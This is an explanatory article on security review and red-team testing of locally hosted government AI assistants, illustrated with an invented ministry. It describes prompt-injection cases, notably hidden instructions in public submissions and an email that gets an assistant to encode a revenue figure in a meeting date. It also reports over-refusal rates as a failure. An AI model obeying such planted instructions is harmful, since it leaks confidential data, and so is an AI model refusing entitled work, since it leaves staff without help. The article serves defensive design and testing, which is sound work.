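# Red-team testing and security review of locally hosted AI assistants in government before deployment

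## What a locally hosted government assistant is and how it works

A locally hosted AI assistant is an application, built around a language model, that an organisation runs on infrastructure it controls, either its own servers or an isolated private network inside a commercial cloud. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Government bodies use these assistants to search guidance, summarise long files and draft replies. The files may include personnel records or advice to ministers, so a body has good reason to check, before its staff use the assistant, whether it will retrieve or write something it should not. The usual checks are a security review and a red-team exercise, which is a deliberate attempt to make the assistant fail.

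Some governments already use locally hosted assistants. In November 2026, South Korean civil servants gained full access to Solar Pro 4, a model from the start-up Upstage, inside the government's closed administrative network (The Korea Times, *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on gov't network*, 2026). Finland is moving more cautiously. Its foreign ministry began piloting an assistant called UMAI on 13 October 2026, with a limited group of users and only for the country's lowest level of classified information (Helsinki Times, *Foreign Ministry introduces secure AI system for classified government data*, 2026).

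The word "assistant" covers everything that staff use: the model, its standing instructions, the document search, the filters, the interface and the logs. Even a model that works exactly as intended will repeat a confidential file if the document search supplies it, yet people who discuss the safety of "the AI" often mean only the model.

### One question, from login to log

The example throughout is an invented ministry whose 2,000 staff ask its assistant a total of 20,000 questions a day. The assistant searches three sets of documents: general guidance that all staff may read, personnel cases, and confidential advice to ministers. One morning, a team manager asks it what she has to do when a member of her team has been ill for more than four weeks.

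She types this into the interface application, as the Singapore Government's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application* calls it. This generic diagram of a large language model (LLM) application accompanies a set of security controls. She has already logged in, and the ministry's identity system has supplied her name, unit and user groups. Those groups determine what the assistant may show her. In a careless build, the interface confirms that she works at the ministry but doesn't pass her groups on, and the search runs under a single technical account that can open every file.

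The search relies on work done earlier. When the ministry set up the assistant, software cut its documents into passages of a few hundred words, and a small auxiliary model turned each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A database called the vector store holds the lists together with the text. The manager's question now goes through the same conversion, and the software compares the result with the stored passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

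cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software then returns the passages with the highest scores, perhaps five of them. The formula doesn't include whether the user is permitted to see a passage, so a case note about a colleague's five-week absence may well score higher than the sick-leave policy because it closely matches the manager's question. Access rules have to be added to the search as a separate condition, which somebody has to build and keep up to date.

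Next the application joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as "answer only from the documents supplied"), the five passages, any earlier turns of the conversation and the question into one input for the model. Searching a document store and adding the passages found to the input before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Labels usually mark where each part begins, but the model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to give the operator's instructions more weight than a sentence in a retrieved memo, so a memo that contains something phrased as an order can change the answer.

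The model generates its reply one token at a time. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. At 20,000 questions a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers will appear about twice a day.

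The exchange does not change the model's parameters. If the assistant seems to remember the manager tomorrow, the application has stored her text and inserted it again. But if a government body has fine-tuned its model, meaning trained it further on its own dataset, some of that dataset may be recoverable from the model itself. The Singapore Government diagram places fine-tuning in a development environment, separate from the runtime environment where staff use the fine-tuned model.

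Before the answer reaches the manager, it may pass through a filter, a separate check that blocks or edits the model's input or output. Some filters match simple patterns, such as the format of a national insurance number, and others are small models that classify text as acceptable or not. Most examine the wording but don't check what the reader is allowed to see. A filter built to catch abuse or instructions for making weapons will let through a calm, accurate summary of a colleague's illness, even if the manager isn't allowed to see it.

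The interface then displays the answer, often with links to the passages behind it. Solar Pro 4 can cite its sources this way, and its vendor, Upstage, told The Korea Times that this makes it reliable enough for public-sector work. Citations are useful because they help readers check an answer, but readers still have to check it. A link can also reveal whom a file concerns if the file's title names that person.

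The last component is the log, which records who asked what and when, which passages the search returned, and what the model answered. Investigators will want all of this if something goes wrong. But the log also holds a second copy of any confidential text that passed through the assistant, and the original access rules do not automatically apply to that copy. An administrator with no right to read advice to ministers may be able to read it in the log.

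### Why public bodies host locally

Public chatbots run on their providers' computers, so pasting a draft treaty into one sends it to the provider. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the UK Department for Business and Trade, gives this as the reason for the department's self-hosting approach in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. She warns that public tools might expose trade negotiations or personal data that businesses have supplied. Users in her department wanted language models for work such as sorting the articles of free trade agreements by topic or analysing large numbers of consultation responses. Some teams were already running small models on ordinary processors, but stronger models need graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that do the models' arithmetic quickly.

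The department chose to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, on its internal platform, Data Workspace. Lambert calls these models open-source. The department runs them through SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, within a private cloud network isolated from the public internet and open only to authorised users. "Self-hosted" here means that the department controls the network, the choice of model and the list of users, while Amazon supplies the computers.

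Analysts reach the models through a Python package, so the service is more like shared infrastructure than like the example ministry's document-searching assistant. Lambert reports strong engagement and no critical issues in a first trial with 15 users. This is an encouraging sign that the service is useful, but it is weak evidence about security, because the team that built the service wrote the account and 15 cooperative analysts are unlikely to have tried to break it.

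The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Parliament's IT department switched off writing assistants, summarising tools and virtual assistants built into official tablets and phones, because it could not guarantee the safety of functions that send data off the device for processing. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, which relies on emails seen by Politico, says the measure also covered laptops and was temporary, until the department had established what the features share and with whom. Email and calendars stayed on. Staff could send text outside the Parliament without opening a chatbot, simply by pressing "summarise" on an email, and the support desk pointed out that this could happen even when the device was able to do the job itself.

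Switching features off did little to reduce demand. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (2026) reports that by July about 2,100 people, a fifth of the Parliament's staff, were using AI tools in their daily work. Staff already had instructions to keep sensitive information out of AI tools. The Parliament was by then testing its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, the hub is meant to stop members from pasting draft laws into public chatbots. An approved tool that is good enough to use probably protects more documents than a ban, though the Parliament has yet to show this.

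The Hub is only partly local. According to Hardwareluxx's *EPGenAI Hub*, the test version runs Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small on the Parliament's own infrastructure, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet run outside it. The model a user picks from the menu therefore determines whether the text leaves that infrastructure. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* divides the tools differently, placing the Hub on internal infrastructure for confidential data and Llama among the commercial tools for less sensitive tasks. Perhaps the plans changed, or one of the accounts is wrong. A reviewer would have to find out which models run locally, because tests of a local model don't show where an external one sends its input.

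Governments also host assistants locally to gain more control over suppliers. Some countries can compel companies to hand over user data, as Computing notes, and many of the large AI companies are American. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, presented UMAI as part of Europe's effort to depend less on outside providers. The French company Mistral markets its models to customers with this concern. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* reports the company's claim that customers can run its new open-weight model without exposing their knowledge to outsiders. Mistral has a commercial interest in this claim, which holds only for customers who download the model. Mistral also offers the model on its own servers, and customers who use it there still send their data to a provider.

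### What local hosting removes and what it leaves

If the network really is closed, local hosting keeps the ministry's questions and files from reaching an outside model provider. This almost completely removes the risk that the provider will store them, train on them or hand them to a foreign authority.

Local hosting does not keep colleagues out of each other's files. The manager in the example works in the same building and on the same network as the colleague whose illness appears in the case note. If the assistant's search ignores her access rights, it will show her the note even though no data leaves the premises. Sharing equipment between agencies can also widen the problem. The Korean platform serves central and local government from a common pool of GPUs so that agencies don't have to buy their own, but it must then keep each agency's data separate on the shared equipment.

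A closed network still receives job applications, consultation responses and attachments from the public, so hostile documents get in as well. Someone without an account at the ministry can plant a sentence in one of them, and that sentence enters the model's input whenever the search selects the passage containing it.

Faulty software is another risk. The programs that run the model, the vector store and the interface all have flaws, and a downloaded model file can introduce other problems. Attackers are also getting quicker at finding flaws. The European Commission confirmed that the people who attacked its systems in October 2026 had used AI tools, and some of the EU's digital tools were still offline almost a month after the Commission detected the attack, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). Nobody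 has suggested that the attackers got in through an AI assistant, but an assistant with access to three sets of ministry files would be an attractive target for the same methods.

A body that hosts locally also takes over work that a commercial provider would otherwise do for all its customers. It has to install security updates, watch for misuse, replace outdated models and respond if the assistant discloses something it shouldn't, including outside office hours. An open-weight model arrives as a set of files, without the filters that its developer may use with its own hosted version, so the body must choose and maintain those too. Lambert describes her team monitoring how people use the models in order to manage the flow of requests, which is different from looking for abuse. Her team is also trying to fit larger models onto smaller machines to save money. Where this means compressing a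 model, the body needs to test the compressed version, because it may answer differently from the original.

### Reviews, penetration tests, red teams and benchmarks

Security reviews, penetration testing, red-team testing and benchmarks are different things, although suppliers and officials use the terms interchangeably. A security review examines a system's design, configuration, access rights, suppliers and test evidence to support a decision to deploy or refuse it. Penetration testing is a narrower exercise in which specialists, with the owner's permission, try to break into the servers, accounts and network through flaws in the software or its set-up. In red-team testing, people or programs deliberately search for failures by acting as attackers or careless users, often using only the chat window. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a stated scoring rule, used to compare systems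 or versions.

In the example ministry, a penetration tester would try to reach the personnel cases without a valid account. A red-teamer would log in as the manager and ask about her sick colleague in twenty different ways. A benchmark might contain 500 questions about leave and pay, with agreed answers, and the ministry would rerun it after every change of model. The security reviewer would read these results alongside the permission settings and the supplier's contract.

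The Korean platform uses network infrastructure that passed a security review by the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. The Korea Times rightly reports this as a point in the platform's favour, but approval of a network does not establish whether an assistant running on it will show a manager her colleague's medical history. An agency that connects its own files to the platform has to test for that itself.

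## What counts as unauthorised content

The ministry has to write down what counts as a failure before it can test whether the assistant shows a manager her colleague's medical history. It needs two definitions because the assistant both fetches and writes text. Unauthorised retrieval means fetching a passage that the user, or anyone else who will see the answer, has no right to see. Unauthorised generation means producing content that the ministry's rules forbid, whether or not the assistant fetched a protected document.

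Neither definition mentions intent. *ControlNET* (2025), which proposes a firewall for RAG systems, defines unauthorised access as an attack in which someone with a valid account crafts queries to extract another client's documents. That is too narrow for a government body, because documents can also be exposed by accident. The manager asked an ordinary question about sick leave, and her colleague's case note was as exposed as if she had gone looking for it.

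Either failure can happen without the other. Suppose the search puts the case note into the model's input, but the model answers from the sick-leave policy alone. The manager sees a correct and harmless answer, but the retrieval was still unauthorised, because the note is now in the log and the same question may reveal it later. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), a study of assistants that remember conversations, points out that scoring the answer cannot detect this. A tester has to check what the search returned.

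Checks on access to documents cannot stop some kinds of unauthorised generation. If the manager asks for help with a performance review, the assistant might write that her colleague seems depressed, with no document as a basis. If a personnel officer opens a case she is allowed to read, the assistant might recommend dismissal, although the ministry's rules allow only people to make such recommendations.

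The definitions cover facts as well as wording. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter stopped longer stretches of text from being copied, but a simulated attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one of the models. To protect the fact that a colleague has had surgery, the ministry's rule has to cover every way of stating it.

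### The user and the purpose

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. A description of a flow must state whom the information concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes, and a "Confidential" marking on a file provides only part of that description.

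The system therefore requires more than a job title. In the invented clinic used for testing, a doctor needs a role that permits access to the document and, for anything about an individual, a recorded assignment to that patient. Of 2,520 test requests, 367 came from someone with a suitable role but no assignment, and a check on roles alone would have allowed them all. The role must also fit the setting, so the system refuses a doctor who is acting as an administrator. In the ministry, a manager who sits on a grievance panel may read the panel's papers for that purpose, but not when she is writing her team's appraisals.

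Checking whether a case is assigned to an officer is only a rough substitute for checking why she is reading it. A personnel officer who reads an assigned case out of curiosity passes every check. Software can require her to enter a reason and record it, but somebody has to review the log to find out whether the reason was true.

### Access control, step by step

Each file in the ministry's document system has an access-control list, which names the people or groups who may open it. When the software cuts a file into passages, it copies this list onto every passage, so a paragraph about a five-week absence keeps the restrictions of the case file it came from. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, recommend doing this at the start because permissions added later are easier to get wrong.

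When the manager asks her question, the application sends her user groups along with it, and the database searches only the passages that those groups may read. Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, write the condition like this:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, d a document, q the question, u the user, θ the minimum relevance score and P the access policy. The cosine score determines whether a document meets the first condition but has no bearing on the second. In their tests on a collection shared by several organisations, searches without the second condition returned another organisation's data in 98–100% of probes, and adding the condition stopped the leakage.

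Many systems fetch the best matches from the whole collection and then discard the ones the user may not see, because this order is easier to build. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as insufficient on its own, since the forbidden text has already been retrieved and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

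Late filtering also produces worse answers. If the software fetches α times as many passages as it needs, it runs short when the forbidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α, according to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026). For example, if it fetches 20 passages to keep five, α is 4, and it runs short when more than 75% of the 20 are forbidden. A question about long sickness absence resembles dozens of case notes, so 18 of the 20 passages might be notes that the manager cannot open, leaving her two passages of policy.

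The ministry could build a separate index for its most sensitive collection, the advice to ministers, that most searches don't use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this option strong, though it means duplicating documents that belong in more than one index.

A second check comes just before the text enters the model's input. This check should use the original permissions in the document system, because the copied lists go out of date. In the strict version that Thornton and colleagues specify, the search returns only the identifiers of candidate passages, a gate checks each one, and the store releases text only for those the gate approves. The gate refuses any passage that no rule permits. The assistant has no account of its own, which prevents the careless design of giving a single technical account access to every file.

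### Why telling the model to keep a secret is weaker

Putting everything into the input and using the system prompt to tell the model not to discuss personnel cases with managers would be simpler than the gate but less reliable. The gate compares lists, and the same lists give the same result however a manager words her question. The model computes probabilities from all the text in its input, including her wording and the forbidden note, so the instruction makes disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out. If 200 of the ministry's 20,000 daily questions touch on forbidden material and the instruction works 99.9% of the time, the assistant would still leak something about once every five days.

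Thornton and colleagues measured how well language models judge who should have access to documents. They first tested their access gate on 105 invented clinic documents labelled by people, and it decided all 2,520 requests as the policy required. Any correctly built gate would do this, so the result confirms that the software worked but is little evidence that the policy was sensible. When language models wrote the labels instead, across seven configurations of six models, they gave the right sensitivity level for 78–86% of documents but the right access list for only 23–80%. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the access decisions changed between runs.

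The researchers' explanation is convincing. An access list records somebody's decision, and the text of a medical note doesn't contain that decision, so a more capable model cannot find it there either. Their reference labels are open to question because they could not separate a model's errors from the disagreement that might exist between two human labellers, but the changes between runs don't depend on those labels. A separate test used 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The most accurate configuration agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time but still allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

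The gate applies its rule every time, even when the result is wrong. If a clerk files a case note under general guidance, for example, the gate will release it to all 2,000 staff. The ministry has moved the risk from the model to its own filing, where a person can at least find and correct the mistake.

### Everyone who will see the answer

Checking the user's access rights is enough only if no one else will read the assistant's output. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that everyone in an exchange must be allowed to see every passage the assistant uses. In their main scenario, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains a hidden request for a project's revenue. The assistant finds the figure in Alice's mailbox and drafts a reply proposing a meeting on a date that encodes it. Alice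 sees only a polite invitation and sends it, which gives Bob the figure.

Alice had the right to read every passage in that exchange, so a check on her rights alone would have passed them all. A filter on the output would have found only a date. Detecting hidden instructions does not always work, and Bob can keep trying. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the system should check the rights of Alice, Bob and anyone copied in before it gives the model any text. In the notation above, P(v, d) must equal "permit" for every viewer v.

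Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuned models, which may reproduce their training data. A user may have access to such a model only if she may read every document used to train it. To choose the documents, one can draw a line from each document to each person who may read it, then look for a group of people and a set of documents in which every person connects to every document. This is called a biclique, and a model trained on its documents is safe to give to its people. Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, they collect all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. They keep the result with the largest product of people and documents.

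Suppose the ministry has 10,000 guidance documents open to all 2,000 staff, and 3,000 personnel cases that only five senior officers may read in full. A model trained on the guidance alone scores 2,000 users × 10,000 documents, or 20 million. Adding the cases lowers the score to 5 × 13,000, or 65,000, because only the five officers could use the model. Under this method, the ministry would train on the guidance alone. For most public bodies, this is a good reason to keep confidential files in the document search and out of fine-tuning.

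The argument is sound if the access lists are correct, but the paper acknowledges that lists change and contain errors. The argument also depends on the system having information about who the readers are. An email has named recipients, but a briefing that somebody will project in a meeting does not. Liu's rule for such cases is to treat unknown viewers as the general public and use only public material, which is safe but would make the assistant nearly useless for preparing the meeting.

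Letters to outsiders are harder still, because a citizen who asks why the ministry refused her application has no access to its internal files, yet the official must consult them to write an honest reply. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this by letting Alice consent to the use of restricted text. But in their scenario Alice approves a draft without noticing what it contains, so consent protects her only if the assistant shows her, before it writes, which restricted passages it would use and for whom. Microsoft employs the researchers and sells Copilot Tuning, a product that uses their method for fine-tuned models, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

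Liu offers some independent support. He labelled each item in an assistant's memory with the people present when it was recorded, and later included the item in the model's input only if every current viewer was on the label. Across 10,000 simulated conversation histories, none of the 200,000 inputs built this way contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of those built by search without the labels. The histories were artificial, and the experiment assumed that everyone was correctly identified, which a real ministry would have to ensure separately.

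### ARBITER: language models as gatekeepers

Access lists are laborious to maintain. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that runs entirely locally and uses language models to enforce roles instead. Administrators describe each role in ordinary sentences. An input filter uses a model to identify which roles might plausibly pose the question, and blocks the question if the user's role is not among them. The system then adds the user's role to the search query to favour suitable passages, and discards any passage with a cosine score below 0.5. The model writes an answer, a smaller model checks it against the passages, and an output filter checks once more whether the user's role may read the result.

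The researchers lacked real company data, so they used the fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each type of character may cast only certain spells. A wizard who asked about a healing spell, for example, should have been refused. The document store held 603 spell descriptions. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time with Qwen2.5-14B, the best of four models.

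That figure combines two error rates that matter in different ways. ARBITER caught 91% of the 261 forbidden questions and let through about 24 (9%). Of the questions it blocked, 87% were forbidden, which implies that it also refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones (28%).

In the ministry, forbidden questions would be much rarer than in this test. If 200 of the 20,000 daily questions were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, ARBITER would let through about 18 forbidden questions a day and refuse about 5,500 legitimate ones. Its accuracy would fall to about 72% because the mix of questions had changed. Error rates from a fantasy game won't carry over exactly, but a system would need much lower error rates before either number became acceptable.

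A plain filter that compared the user's role with the tags on each spell did better, making 91% of decisions correctly with the same model. By the same calculation, it let through about 2% of the forbidden questions. In some of the filter's failures, it had withheld the document but the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. The filter also refused about a quarter of the legitimate questions. Lorenzo and colleagues partly attribute this to the 0.5 threshold, which discarded relevant passages. They accept that ARBITER may not be good enough for classified documents, and they did not measure how much its extra steps slow the assistant down.

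### Hard cases

The existence of a file can itself be confidential. If the manager asks about her colleague and the assistant replies that she lacks permission to open "Disciplinary investigation", it has revealed that there is an investigation. Trying to find out whether a document is in a collection is called membership inference, and *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, lists it among the main attacks. An assistant can also reveal a file by asking a clarifying question, such as which of two investigations the manager meant. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore requires the access check to come before the user sees any list of candidates. For personnel cases and advice to ministers, the ministry should count a revealed title as unauthorised retrieval and have the assistant give the same reply whether a file is forbidden or absent.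 This will make it harder for an official to notice that she has lost access by mistake, so the reply should tell her whom to ask.

Even when an assistant silently withholds a forbidden document, that document may affect the order of the permitted results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that it have no influence on them. Liu's system keeps forbidden documents from taking up places in the results but still computes its ranking statistics from the whole collection. This leak is minor for most ministry files.

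Permitted facts can also become sensitive when someone combines them. The manager may see that her colleague is away every Tuesday, that he claims travel to a street with a cancer clinic, and that he has asked about pension rules. An assistant that infers from this that he has cancer has retrieved nothing forbidden. Liu's rule, which limits a summary's readers to people who may read every source, doesn't prevent the inference, because she may read them all. The ministry can only treat this as unauthorised generation, with a rule such as "do not infer a named person's health". Models and filters have to enforce that rule, so it will sometimes fail. Where the stakes justify it, the ministry can keep one of the sources out of the assistant.

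Permissions can change after indexing. Suppose the manager moves to another unit on Monday morning and the index copies permissions every night. She keeps her old access for the rest of the day, and at the ministry's average of ten questions per person, she could ask about ten questions under rights she no longer has. The delay grows if an update fails, since with metadata filters a policy change requires updating every passage it covers. Checking the original permissions almost eliminates the delay. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, prefer to keep permissions and vectors in a single database, so there is no second copy to become outdated. Neither remedy covers text already in the conversation. If Friday's chat contains a case note and the manager reopens the chat on Monday, the application must check her access to the note again before sending it to the model. Whether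 text is authorised should depend on the user's rights each time it enters the input.

If a personnel officer pastes a summary she may read into an email to the whole unit, the disclosure is hers, because the assistant did nothing unauthorised when it wrote the summary. But if the assistant drafted that email and could see the recipients, it produced unauthorised content, because the recipients were then part of its audience. In Liu's system, showing an item to a wider audience requires an explicit decision about that item, and text derived from the item doesn't inherit the permission. A government assistant could borrow this idea by printing the restriction on the answer, so that the officer at least sees it before forwarding the text.

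The last case is a lucky guess. A manager asks why a colleague is off work. The model has retrieved no case note, but it suggests burnout and happens to be right. *Privacy Conductor* acknowledges that its gate controls what the model receives but not what it writes. If the ministry forbids speculation about a named person's health, the guess is unauthorised generation, whether or not it is correct. Neither the manager nor a tester who sees only the answer can tell the guess from a leak. The retrieval log can show whether the model received a document, but not whether it learned the fact in training.

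### When refusal is the failure

An assistant that refused every question would pass any test that counted only leaks. Thornton and colleagues also count a wrongly refused request as a violation. When GPT-5.4 wrote the labels, the gate wrongly granted only 9 of the 2,520 requests, the best result of any configuration, so a ministry that looked only at leaks would have chosen that model. But the gate also refused 100 of the 259 requests that it should have granted, or 39%.

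Refusals also create a security risk. An official whose approved assistant refuses her requests several times a day may paste the file into a public chatbot instead, much as staff at the European Parliament kept using AI tools after the switch-off.

Strict controls differ in how much they hinder entitled users. Filtering by access list before the search hinders them very little and can even help them, because forbidden passages no longer take up places in the results. In Liu's experiment, the share of relevant, permitted items that reached the top five was 0.30 higher with the audience check than without it. Entitled users lose useful answers when access lists are too narrow, when a label locks a whole document because of one paragraph, and when filters judge by wording. A filter that blocks every mention of illness would stop the manager's question about sick leave, which the assistant is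 meant to answer.

Some questions are only partly forbidden. The manager might ask what the rules on long absences are and how the ministry applied them in its last three cases. The assistant should explain the rules from the guidance and say that it can't help with individual cases. It should word that refusal the same way whether or not any such cases exist.

Before testing begins, the ministry should therefore set limits for each collection on how many forbidden requests may get through and how many legitimate ones the assistant may refuse. For advice to ministers, it might tolerate the refusal of one legitimate request in ten to avoid even a single leak. General guidance is open to all staff, so any refusal there on access grounds is a fault.

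## What a security review should establish before deployment

The security review collects the evidence for deciding whether the ministry's 2,000 staff may use the assistant. It works well as a list of claims about the assistant, each with the evidence that would support it and a finding that would defeat it. Nuclear and aviation engineers argue for the safety of their designs similarly. The ministry should write down the defeating findings before it tests anything, because a project team that is eager to launch can explain away almost any result afterwards.

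| Claim | Supporting evidence | Defeating finding |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry knows the assistant's boundary and data flows | A diagram that matches recorded network traffic; an inventory of models, stores, accounts and logs | A connection, model or copy of data missing from the diagram |
| No user can retrieve beyond their rights | Search logs from test accounts, compared with the original permissions | One forbidden passage in one set of search results |
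| Hostile documents cannot trigger harmful actions | A short list of what the assistant is able to do; planted instructions that have no effect | A planted instruction that sends, changes or discloses something |
| Forbidden content is rare enough under a stated level of attack | Failure rates for each type of content and attacker, set against limits fixed beforehand | A rate above its limit, or one failure of a type the ministry will not tolerate at all |
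| The model and software are what the ministry thinks they are | Matching file fingerprints and a record of every download | A file that doesn't match, or whose origin nobody can explain |
| The ministry would detect a leak | Staged leaks that staff notice within a set time | A staged leak that nobody notices |
| The ministry can switch the assistant off | A timed rehearsal outside office hours | No one on duty with both the authority and the password |

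### Gathering the evidence

Some governments already publish part of the evidence needed for the first claim. *Parlex*, a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a tool that searches parliamentary debates and questions for about 400 civil servants in a pilot. It lists the tool's owner, data sources, model, hosting and network restrictions. The record places the applications and databases in Amazon's London data centre, but it doesn't say where the language model runs, only that it is on Microsoft's Azure service. It also lists GPT-4o as the model that turns text into vectors, although developers normally use a separate model for that. Both may be errors in the record, and a reviewer could settle them by comparing it with the actual network traffic.

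The Parlex record lists risks such as inaccurate summaries, outdated data and slow responses, but not leaks or hostile documents. Leaving those out is defensible for a tool that reads only published records, but a ministry that copied the list for an assistant handling personnel cases would miss the main dangers.

Hostile instructions will eventually reach the assistant, so the reviewer needs to know what it could do if it followed one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. If the ministry's assistant has no means of sending email, a hidden instruction to send one will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

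Testing adds weaker evidence. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends listing every source the assistant reads and planting a few innocent-looking documents that contain instructions. Testers then ask ordinary questions that lead the assistant to those documents. If the assistant obeys an instruction and causes harm, the security claim being tested is false, but even after ignoring twenty instructions it may obey the next.

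The basic evidence of a model's origin is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Any alteration to the file changes the hash. The ETSI standard requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, so the ministry can compute the hash of its own download and compare. A match shows that the file arrived unaltered, but not that its developer trained the model carefully. The standard therefore also requires organisations to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Organisations that choose a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, add controls and share the justification with their users.

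To test detection, the ministry can plant a canary, a unique and harmless string, in a protected document, have a tester extract it through the assistant, and measure how long it takes someone to notice. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs, and a log that nobody reads doesn't show that the ministry would detect a leak. A program that scans answers for canaries will catch a copied passage but miss a paraphrase, so some staged leaks should be paraphrases. IMDA warns that canaries can affect how an assistant behaves and advises using them sparingly.

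Switching off the assistant may take more than closing the chat window, which can leave the search service running and its accounts active. ETSI requires operators to create and test incident and recovery plans, and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. The ministry should also rehearse a day without the assistant, because if staff can no longer answer letters without it, managers will hesitate to switch it off when they need to.

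### One claim in full

To establish that no user can retrieve information beyond their access rights, a review should start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what access and for what purpose. The person most likely to cause it is an honest employee who asks about sick leave without seeking restricted information. A manager who wants to know why her colleague is away has the same ordinary account and can reword her question repeatedly. An officer who has just left the personnel unit may want to follow an old case, and the index may still list her former access rights. Administrators who can open the database directly are a separate threat, and the review should record that this claim doesn't cover them.

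The reviewer first reads the configuration, looking for the access filter on the search, the second check before text reaches the model, and any shared technical account that could bypass them.

The next step is to run the searches. If the ministry's documents have 40 distinct access lists, testers place one canary document under each and set up 12 accounts that represent the main roles, including one that lost its personnel rights that morning. They ask three questions about each document from each account, which makes 40 × 12 × 3 = 1,440 searches. For each search, a script compares the passages returned with those the document system would let the account open. The claim concerns only retrieval, so nobody has to judge the wording of the answers.

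In the first run, the account that lost its rights still retrieves two personnel canaries. The developers had pointed the second check at the copied permissions, which the ministry updates only at night. After the developers correct this, the testers repeat all 1,440 searches and find no mismatch. The access rule now works for the roles and lists in the test.

The permissions themselves may be wrong. A clerk reads a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 general guidance documents and finds two case notes filed there by mistake. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 67. All staff could already open these files, but few would have known where to look. The assistant will show them in reply to an ordinary question about sick leave, which makes an old filing error much more serious.

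The ministry searches the guidance for staff numbers and case references, moves the files it finds and reads a second sample of 300. It finds no errors in this sample, which is encouraging, but dozens could remain elsewhere. The results support a narrower claim than the original: no test account retrieved anything that the document system forbids, and an unknown but probably small number of case notes are still in the wrong place.

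Someone has to accept or refuse the remaining risk. Parlex has a named senior responsible owner, the director of the team that built it, which is reasonable for a tool that searches public records. For personnel cases, the decision should belong to the director of personnel, who is responsible for the files and has less to gain from launching on time. She can approve the guidance collection and hold back the cases, or approve both on conditions. In this example she approves both for six months, provided staff can report a misplaced file from the answer itself and someone repeats the search for case references every week. Her name, the risk she accepted and the approval's expiry date go into the record.

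### Singapore's procedure and its thresholds

IMDA sets out a procedure for the testing part of a security review. The procedure draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and it covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

An organisation begins by listing how people will use the application and which of the five risks each use raises. It then rates how severe and how likely the harm is. For instance, links to other systems make an attack more severe, and fine-tuning can make undesirable content more likely by weakening the model's safeguards. The organisation uses these ratings to decide how much to test and to set thresholds, the scores that the application has to reach.

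Testers first treat the application as a closed box and check whether its answers meet expectations. They then test components such as the search, the system prompt and the filters, either alone or by removing one and observing what changes. IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look satisfactory, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents. At the ministry, switching off an output filter in a test environment would show whether the filter alone was preventing disclosures.

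In the last step, the organisation compares the scores with its thresholds and reads the individual failures. An application that is 99% accurate can still be dangerous if the remaining 1% includes its most harmful answers. If the language model that scores the answers (the judge model) is faulty, it can make a sound application look bad. The organisation may then tighten or relax a threshold, but it must document the evidence for the change.

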